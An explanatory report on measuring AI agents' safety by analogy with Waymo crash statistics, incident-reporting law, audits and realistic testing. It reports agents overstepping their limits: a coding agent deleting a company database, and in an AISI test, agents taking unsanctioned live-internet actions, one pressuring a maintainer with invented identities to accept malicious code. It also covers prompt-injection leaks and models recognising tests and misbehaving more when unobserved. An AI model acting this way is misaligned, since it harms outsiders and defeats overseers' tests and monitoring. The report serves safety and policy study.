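The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in July 2026. The main difficulty was that companies and people don't report the same incidents. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, including a third of those that cause injury, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

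In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 company reports from 2021 to 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed about a quarter of these because the car was off the public road, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same incident in a car without expensive sensors or a well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

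Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about the police. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents would have put the rate at about 7.4 per million miles, roughly 80% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would have put it 88% below the human rate. The researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Their judgements agree reasonably well with other evidence, as the reports mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

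An agent's software may log every mistake, while office workers correct most of their own without reporting them. Comparing the agent's log with the mistakes that staff report would be like comparing all 372 Waymo incidents with police records of human drivers' crashes.

### Small samples and different streets

The results varied a good deal between cities. The ranges in the last column treat crashes as independent and the human rate as exact:

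| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Difference from human rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

With one fewer crash in Austin, Waymo's crash rate there would have been 48% below the human rate instead of 4% above it, and with one more it would have been 55% above. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and estimates that its rate of injury crashes is 84% below the human rate. Small numbers of crashes can also make a system look safer than it is. None of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied was fatal, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human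 drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

San Francisco is harder to explain by chance, because Waymo puts its reduction in injury crashes there at 90%. Part of the explanation is the choice of human drivers. Waymo uses crash data from the counties where it operates, for passenger vehicles on similar roads, and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human rate to match. In Phoenix, that correction accounts for the whole difference between the two human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues found 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, and

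1.33 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.96,

which is almost exactly Waymo's figure of 1.95. In San Francisco the same correction raises their 1.27 to only 1.87, whereas Waymo uses 6.71.

Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city. Waymo's current rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the corrected one for the wider area. Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer one for a taxi that operates mainly downtown.

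The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Nearly half of the 64 driverless Waymos had nobody inside when they crashed, which left fewer people to injure. That cannot explain the airbag figures, though, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but in an insurance study the company cites, its property damage claims were still 86% lower than those for recent models.

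### What is a mile for an agent?

A mile makes a good unit of exposure because it is the same length for everyone and governments already estimate how many people drive. It is not perfect, since a mile on a motorway carries different risks from a mile downtown, and both comparisons left motorways out. Agents have several plausible units, and these can disagree about which of two agents is safer. Suppose agent A handles short requests and agent B handles long jobs, and all their harmful incidents are equally serious:

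| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours of work | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Users | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmful incidents | 50 | 40 |
| Incidents per 100,000 tasks | 5 | 40 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Incidents per 1,000 users | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Agent A looks eight times safer per task and twice as safe per user, while agent B looks two and a half times safer per hour. An insurer that charges per user would prefer A. But someone who wants a long task done learns little from A's record on short ones.

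Developers can also change these rates without changing the harm. A model that works twice as fast has twice as many incidents per hour, and counting each step of a job as a separate task may cut the rate per task by a factor of ten.

It is often better to measure a particular harm against the opportunities for it, such as wrong payments per 10,000 payments. This rate means the same thing for a fast agent and a slow one. But a rate per requested action would leave out some of the worst cases, such as when an agent destroyed PocketOS's database though nobody had asked it to delete anything. For this kind of harm, the denominator should be every task in which the agent was able to delete data.

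Incidents also need a unit. Waymo points out that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the first figure would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it is. If an agent emails a stranger a file about 300 customers, that could count as one incident, one affected account or 300 affected people. Any of these units would work if the human benchmark uses the same one.

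### The missing human benchmark

Teoh and colleagues had data on about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles of human driving. There is no similar record of errors in office work. A company's auditors may know how many invoices its clerks paid twice, but the company probably doesn't know how many of its emails went to the wrong person, let alone how many per thousand sent.

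Some of an agent's work has no human counterpart. Few people would pay an assistant to read every newsletter they receive, so without an agent nobody would read them, and there would be no risk of injected instructions.

People also tend to have more work done when it costs less. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per task as a person, but does twenty times as many tasks, makes twice as many mistakes in total. Teoh and colleagues raise the same concern about robotaxis, whose benefit could shrink or reverse if they add to traffic. Waymo replies that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That holds only if its trips mostly replace human driving, because a trip that nobody would otherwise have made adds a small risk, however good the driver.

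Severity is also easier to classify for cars. Police already grade injuries, and it is clear whether an airbag deployed. Financial losses from an agent's mistakes can be measured about as easily, but there is no agreed scale for the severity of information leaks. Waymo can also learn something about rare, serious crashes from common, minor ones, since the same kinds of collision cause both. This inference can fail even for cars. Antilock brakes, for example, prevented crashes without reducing deaths overall. The inference is weaker still for agents. A low rate of mistyped calendar entries gives little reason to expect few leaks, because the two have different causes.

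### One flaw in every copy

Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another. This is mostly reasonable for crashes, because a collision in Phoenix usually has nothing to do with one in Austin.

But the cars share software, so they share its faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a fault that could make them drive at speed into motorway construction zones. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reported that Waymo believed all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the fault, although it had caused only a little over a dozen known incidents. A recall the month before covered cars that might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Each fault mattered only when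 a car came across a construction zone or a flooded lane, so the incidents were spread out and Waymo had time to respond.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected Waymo's whole local fleet at once. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that the company could not keep up, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, according to Fortune (2025), and Waymo paused the service. Human confirmation had worked while few cars needed it at the same time. The crash statistics barely reflect the episode, because they include a car that blocks an intersection only if there is a collision.

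With agents, an attacker can deliberately cause the equivalent of a power cut by emailing the same injected instruction to every user of a product on one morning. The attacker doesn't have to wait for each copy of the agent to come across it.

Suppose a million people use the email assistant, and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious leak in a year. The developer would see about 100 leaks a year, nearly always between 80 and 120. Now suppose instead that leaks come only from shared flaws. Each year there is a 1% chance that attackers find one and use it on 10,000 people before the developer can repair it. The long-run average is the same,

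0.01 × 10,000 = 100 leaks a year,

but in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens.

For flaws shared across users, a year without leaks counts as only one trial. The developer would need 300 such years to show that the annual chance of a leak from a shared flaw is below 1%, and adding users would not reduce that number. After one such year, an analyst who treated the million users as independent trials would apply the rule of three and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the assistant leaks at most three people's data a year, though the true average is more than thirty times higher.

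Less extreme clustering also makes the estimated rate less certain. If 100 users suffer unrelated leaks in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 81 to 122 leaks a year. If the 100 leaks came from four flaws that each affected 25 people, the developer has seen only four independent events, and the interval widens to about 27 to 256.

### Refunds, code changes and the data they need

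Some agent tasks could still support a record much like Waymo's. The best candidates are tasks that people already do in large numbers and whose outcomes someone can check.

Refunds are probably the easiest case. Each request is a unit of exposure, the shop's employees provide the human benchmark, and the severity of a mistake can be measured in money. Unlike Waymo, the shop can also randomly assign each request to the agent or an employee. Auditors would then review the decisions without knowing who made them, so that they applied the same standard to both. If employees get 2% of refunds wrong and the agent 1%, about 2,300 requests for each would give the shop an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes a request, the audit would take around 390 hours.

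Such a trial measures ordinary mistakes well but could miss a trick that customers share online later. The shop should therefore track its largest group of related losses as well as its average loss, and cap the total the agent can refund in a day.

Code changes have a human benchmark too, because programmers and agents often work on the same project. The project's history records which changes somebody later had to reverse, and companies can trace many outages to a particular change. The difficulty is matching, since programmers may give the agent easier work. Suppose an agent makes 900 easy changes and 100 hard ones, while the programmers make 100 easy and 900 hard ones:

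| | Agent: later reversed | Programmers: later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy changes | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Hard changes | 12 of 100 (12%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All changes | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

The agent does worse on both kinds of work, yet its overall record looks three times better. A company would therefore have to compare records within each kind of work, just as driving in San Francisco has to be compared with other driving there. It would also have to follow each change for some months, because a security hole can go unnoticed much longer than a bug that crashes the program on the first day.

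The main obstacle to producing a record like Waymo's elsewhere is that nobody else has the denominators, such as miles driven or tasks attempted. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, another robotaxi company, that people might have reported to the police. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the necessary mileage. Public lists of agent failures have the same problem, since they seldom include the number of successful tasks.

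IIHS wants federal regulators to make every company report its mileage and to reorganise the crash database, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that Waymo supports better reporting. Most of what Teoh and colleagues ask for has an equivalent for agents:

| Driverless cars | Agents |
|---|---|
| Miles by month, place and type of operation | Tasks by month, kind, connected tools and level of human approval |
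| One main record for each crash | One record for each incident, listing the accounts it affected |
| Who was driving just before impact | Whether the agent, the user or another service took the harmful action |
| The injury scale that police use | Money lost, data exposed and time needed for repair |

Records for agents need two further entries, the first of which is the version of the model and its safeguards. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes for a comparison, and it tests each new release separately. An agent's developer could also pool results, but others could detect a bad release only if each record included the version. The second entry is the suspected cause, so that an analyst can recognise 25 leaks from one flaw as a single event.

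With these data, the email assistant's developer could build a respectable record of how well it pays invoices, using accounts clerks as the benchmark. A record of leaks would be much harder to build, because many leaks would never be entered in the database.

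## Reporting harm that is hard to see

A regulator can learn from individual reports of harm even without knowing how much people use a product. US rules require drug companies, device makers, hospitals and the companies behind self-driving cars to report certain incidents:

| Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company | A side effect that is both serious and unexpected | 15 calendar days |
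| Drug company | Any other side effect | Quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly |
| Device maker | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the danger to the public requires urgent action |
| Hospital | A death or serious injury that a device may have caused | 10 working days |
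| Maker or operator of a self-driving car | A crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, requires a tow truck or hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 calendar days |
| Maker or operator of a self-driving car | Most lesser crashes with property damage | The 15th of the next month |

### Side effects of drugs and devices

The drug rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, requires a company to review what it learns about side effects from any source, including doctors, trials and scientific papers. The company must report a side effect within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected. Serious side effects include death, hospitalization and birth defects. A side effect is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it, or mentions only something milder or vaguer. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label warns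 only of hepatitis. The company must report even if nobody has shown that the drug was responsible, presumably because a link may become visible only after several reports.

Patients and health professionals can also report directly to the FDA through MedWatch, according to the agency's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program*. For years, drug reports went into a database called FAERS and device reports into one called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system that replaced FAERS immediately and was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May. The agency had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases.

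These reports can't show how often a side effect occurs. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* explains that people under-report, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the agency doesn't know how often people use the device. A patient may never connect a headache with a new implant, and a doctor who does may not fill in the form. Hospitals also do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and the rules for hospitals do not cover doctors' offices, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. FDA's new monitoring system cannot give incidence rates either, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system*.

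### Crashes of self-driving cars

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the crash-reporting rules, which apply to 106 named companies. The rules cover crashes involving self-driving cars and the more serious crashes involving cars whose driver-assistance systems need human supervision. They apply only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

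A company's duty to report begins when it receives "notice", which NHTSA defines broadly. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not checked whether the allegation is true. NHTSA wants the report while the evidence is fresh. It expects about 5,400 initial reports a year on self-driving cars and 3,700 on driver assistance, and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare.

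NHTSA gives no estimate of how many crashes companies fail to report. It compares the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints, so a company that doesn't report a serious crash runs a real risk of being found out. NHTSA also found that companies had sometimes mistakenly recorded a driver-assistance system as a self-driving one, or the reverse.

The agency also chose not to require reports of near-misses, because of the extra work for companies. Nor does it require them to report total mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. It calls the programme an early-warning mechanism and says it did not design the programme for comparing companies.

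### Harm without a witness

Most events that trigger an urgent crash report also leave records outside the company, which may include hospital records, a towing invoice or the other driver's statement to the police. Some injuries go unrecorded because people leave a crash with a sore neck and tell nobody, but outsiders are more likely to record severe injuries.

A leaked file may leave no such record, only a line in the agent's log and a message in a stranger's inbox.

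Computer security companies measure how long this kind of harm stays hidden. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Google-owned Mandiant draws on the company's investigations of break-ins during 2025. Intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a victim's systems before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT workers. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access, lasted 393 days on average.

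Only 52% of the victims first found the evidence themselves; an outside organisation told 34%, and the attacker told 14%. Attackers announce themselves mostly when they want a ransom, and they were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. An attacker who wants to read a company's email undetected for a year has no reason to reveal the breach.

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered and hired Mandiant to investigate, so they exclude the ones still hidden. They also describe break-ins by people. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures, not AI. Applying the figures to agents is therefore an inference, but there are reasons to expect an agent's leaks to be harder to notice.

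An agent that follows an injected instruction acts through its owner's account, with its owner's permission to read files and send email. In the log, the leak looks like the assistant sending one of the owner's files, as it does every day. Mandiant found that the intruders who stayed longest often blended in with ordinary administration in a similar way, by using valid passwords and built-in tools. A human intruder who stays for months may make a mistake that reveals him, but an agent can leak a file in seconds, leaving no intruder to find afterwards.

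The damage may also come long after the leak. If a criminal uses a stolen tax return to apply for a loan eight months later, the victim has little reason to suspect the email assistant. By then the evidence may be gone too, because many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. In a BRICKSTORM case of average length, a 90-day limit leaves no record of the first 303 days.

The reporting deadlines don't help with harm that is hard to see, because they start to run only when the company learns of the event, so a company that never learns of a leak doesn't have to report it.

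### Three incidents under three AI laws

Lawmakers have begun to write reporting duties for AI. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both require reports of a "critical safety incident", and both define it by the same four events:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals the weights of a model, the numbers that determine its output, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
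- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the company that trained the model must do the reporting.

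Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harm, but only from systems the Act classes as high-risk. The law firm OlarteMoure's summary, *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025), lists death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. An agent that sorts job applications or dispatches ambulances would normally count as high-risk, but an ordinary email assistant probably would not.

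Here is how three incidents would fare, assuming that the model is large enough for the American laws and the system is high-risk in the EU:

| Incident | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruitment agent emails a stranger a file on 300 people | No report | No report | Probably, as a violation of fundamental rights, within 15 days |
| The agent deletes the company's database | No report | No report | Only if the damage is serious, within 15 days |
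| An agent sends an ambulance to the wrong address, and the patient suffers lasting harm | Within 15 days, if this was a "loss of control" | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies |

In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, they will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services when that section of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). In either state, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In the EU, the system's provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, it must do so as soon as it establishes a link between the system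 and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the 15 days are the outer limit.

The ambulance case is uncertain in both states because neither law defines "loss of control". A wrong address looks more like an ordinary mistake than a loss of control, so the developer could argue that it has nothing to report.

One injured person can be enough for a report in California or New York, but a leak or a deletion has to cause more than $1 billion in damage. If each leaked customer record did $100 of harm, an agent would have to leak more than ten million records. Even a leak that large would not qualify if the agent had attached the wrong file by mistake, because mistakes are not among the three listed kinds of conduct. The damage from a coding agent's deletion of a database at PocketOS would have fallen far short of the threshold. Lawmakers set the threshold this high because they wrote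 both laws with catastrophes in mind, so the laws will produce almost no data on the ordinary harm that agents do.

The EU duty would produce more incident reports, though not soon. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation gave August 2026 as the duty's start date. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This will probably delay incident reports in practice. According to AI CERTs, the Act has a separate reporting channel for general-purpose models.

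Other laws can still apply. European data protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data, whether or not AI was involved. The 72 hours also start only when the company becomes aware of the leak.

### Twice the reports and half the harm

Suppose the email assistant's developer improves both its safeguards and its monitoring:

| | First year | Second year |
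|---|---|---|
| Leaks that happen | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share that the developer detects | 10% | 40% |
| Leaks that the developer reports | 100 | 200 |

The true number of leaks has halved, but the reported number has doubled. A newspaper that had only the bottom row would conclude that the assistant had become twice as dangerous. If the developer had instead left the safeguards alone and cut its monitoring so that it detected only 5% of leaks, its reports would have fallen from 100 to 50, and the assistant would have looked safer without being safer.

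The number of reports is the number of leaks multiplied by the share detected, so estimating the number of leaks requires estimating that share. The developer could do this by staging leaks. Suppose its staff send 100 fake files to outside addresses they control, without warning the security team, and the team notices 40. The estimated number of real leaks is then 200 reports / 0.4 = 500. With only 100 staged leaks, the share detected could be from about 31% to 50%, which puts the real total between about 400 and 650. The total could be higher if real attackers hide their leaks better than the staff did.

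Penalties based on the number of reports would make the problem worse, because developers could most easily report fewer leaks by not looking for them. A regulator could instead compare developers on how many staged leaks they catch and how quickly.

### Why reports are still worth having

A report can reveal a new kind of harm even when the rate of harm is unknown. The drug rule therefore sets its shortest deadline for side effects that are missing from the label. A few reports of an unfamiliar liver failure can justify an investigation, even if nobody knows how many patients took the drug.

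Reports can also reveal a shared cause. Suppose 30 companies use the same software to connect their agents to a calendar, and a flaw in it leaks one file at each company. Each company sees only its own leak, which it may blame on a careless employee. Someone with all 30 reports would see that they involve the same software.

That works only if the reports contain the right details. A drug report includes the lot number, the patient's other medicines, whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when they started again. An agent report could include the model's version and tools, and whether the agent repeats the mistake when someone reruns the task with and without the suspicious email. The reporting forms in California and New York only have to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident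 arose from the developer's internal use.

Outsiders will not be able to search those reports for patterns either. Both states exempt them from public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 in California and from 2028 in New York. NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, with private and confidential details removed. Reports about agents need somewhat more secrecy because attackers would read the details too, but the regulator could publish the details once the developer has fixed the flaw.

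Perhaps the most useful trigger for agent reports is the one in the device rule, which covers a malfunction that would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. PocketOS got its data back, so a rule that counts only lasting damage might miss that case, but a malfunction rule would cover it. It would also cover a leak that a safeguard stopped at the last moment. Such near-misses are particularly valuable for informational harm, because a blocked leak leaves a clear log entry, while a successful one may look like ordinary work. NHTSA's objection about the burden still applies. An agent's safeguards may block thousands of actions a day, so the rule would need a high bar for severity. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours a report, 200 reports a year would take a developer 400 hours.

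### Searching for harm before anyone complains

A developer can also look for harm that no user has noticed, starting with the agent's logs. If the agent carries out a million tasks a month and 100 of them leak information, a reviewer who checks 3,000 tasks at random has about a 26% chance of finding at least one leak.

The audit finds far more leaks for the same amount of checking if the reviewer samples more heavily where leaks are likely. Suppose the assistant opened a confidential file and then sent something to an outsider in 20,000 of the million tasks, and these tasks contain 90 of the 100 leaks. Checking 3,000 of them at random covers 15% and should turn up 13 or 14 leaks. Dividing the number found by 0.15 gives an estimate of the total in the group. The other ten leaks are among 980,000 tasks that look harmless, so the developer also needs a small random sample of those, mainly to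 learn whether it has defined the group too narrowly.

A reviewer often can't tell from a log whether the owner wanted a file sent. The simplest remedy is to show the owner a few of last week's messages and ask whether each was intended. The owner then answers five questions carefully instead of rushing through thirty approval prompts a day.

Audits depend on complete logs. Mandiant advises organisations to keep logs for much longer than 90 days, to copy them immediately to a central store so that an intruder can't erase them, and to raise an alarm if logging stops unexpectedly. An agent's log should also include what it read before it acted, because otherwise nobody can trace a leak back to the email that caused it. But a log with years of someone's correspondence is worth stealing, so the developer may prefer to keep the full text only briefly and a list of files, recipients and times for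 longer.

Decoy data can reveal a leak even when the logs show nothing unusual. A company might add 50 invented customers to a file of 10,000, each with an email address that it monitors. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to these addresses, so any message that arrives is evidence that the file has leaked. If an agent leaks the details of 300 customers picked at random, the chance that they include at least one decoy is

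1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

The company learns of the leak only if the thief uses the data, which he may not do for months. If he writes to only 30 of the 300 people, the chance that he contacts a decoy falls to about 14%.

A decoy password works faster because it can raise an alarm the moment anyone tries it. If the access token that the agent found at PocketOS had been a decoy, using it would have alerted the owner and deleted nothing. Decoys need some care, since an agent that sends a newsletter to every customer will set off all 50 alarms. They also don't help with a document that exists only once, such as the owner's tax return.

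Altered data need a different check because nothing has left the company. If an agent has changed a supplier's bank account number, the company can find the error by checking the number with the supplier by telephone. Checking a random sample of suppliers every week would also show roughly how many numbers are wrong, and the largest suppliers' numbers are worth checking before each payment.

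## Tests that reach outsiders, and products that recognise a test

Searching for harm after release is slow, so a developer would rather find an agent's faults in a test. The test has to resemble real use, but an agent that can send real email during a test can harm people outside it. Simulating the outside world protects those people, but the agent may behave differently in a simulation. Regulators met a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road.

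### Volkswagen on the rollers

Regulators traditionally measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with its wheels on rollers and a driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule makes cars comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during a test but much less on the road, where it emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs.

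Researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on the emissions tests. It had sold almost half a million of the affected cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

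European officials began working on a road test in 2011 because they knew diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a road test in which portable instruments on board measure emissions. The laboratory limit for diesels was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and the road test at first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. Europe also kept the laboratory test, which is easier to repeat.

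Testing three cars was enough to expose Volkswagen because a car emits exhaust on every trip and the excess emissions were very large. Revealing rare harm by an AI agent would take far more real-world use.

### Can AI models recognise a test?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests, using a collection of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

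These scores depend partly on the method. The model that produced a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, and questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it does not show that they check for one unprompted or act on the result.

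Even imperfect recognition of tests could badly distort their results. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of tests and 80% of real tasks, and does something harmful in 10% of the tasks it treats as real but in none of those it treats as tests. Testers would see harm in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of tasks, while users would see it in 0.8 × 10% = 8%.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model talked about being tested so often.

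The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed some of the internal features the model uses to represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports similar experiments on open models. Steering Qwen3 away from test awareness raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out in realistic scenarios from 20.1% to 41.8%. But steering another model, QwQ, towards test awareness also raised its share, from 36.2% to 56.3%, perhaps because QwQ treated the harm as pretend. When other researchers added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, the models' answers changed only slightly.

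A model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from ordinary chats using the internal activity of six open models, though the prompts also differed in style, which may have helped. Yet the models showed any sign of awareness in at most 6.1% of their answers, and the internal signal barely predicted which ones. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code differently in tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a gap between tests and real use remained, of seven percentage points in one model and 65 in a smaller one.

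Volkswagen's engineers wrote a switch to deceive regulators, and investigators could find it in the software. None of these studies shows an AI developer doing that to pass a safety test. A model's ability to recognise a test seems to arise in ordinary training, and Heidari and colleagues found traces of it even in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Volkswagen's switch always made the cars look cleaner than they were on the road, whereas a model that recognises a test may look safer or more dangerous than it is in real use.

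### A realistic test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a much more realistic test in July 2026. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the agents access to the real internet, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It wanted to measure the most the models could do.

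AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test, and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

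The actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. They could probably have stopped the first run days earlier if someone had built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it in an isolated environment, which limited what it could do. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI had given the agents their internet connection, so they did not break out of their test environment.

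Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI also cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The instructions were partly to blame. Some runs had incorrect instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means, though agents also went too far in some runs with correct instructions. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The security expert Bruce Schneier read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models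 had found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them. Willison (2026) thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" when the filters were off and the agents had internet access.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI agents went rogue again*, that developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent it and still cannot, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one company's training. Both views can be right, because better instructions might have prevented many of the 19 actions, but people who use agents also write incomplete instructions.

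### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

In its first report, AISI called the evidence mixed. During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have thought they were characters in the exercise.

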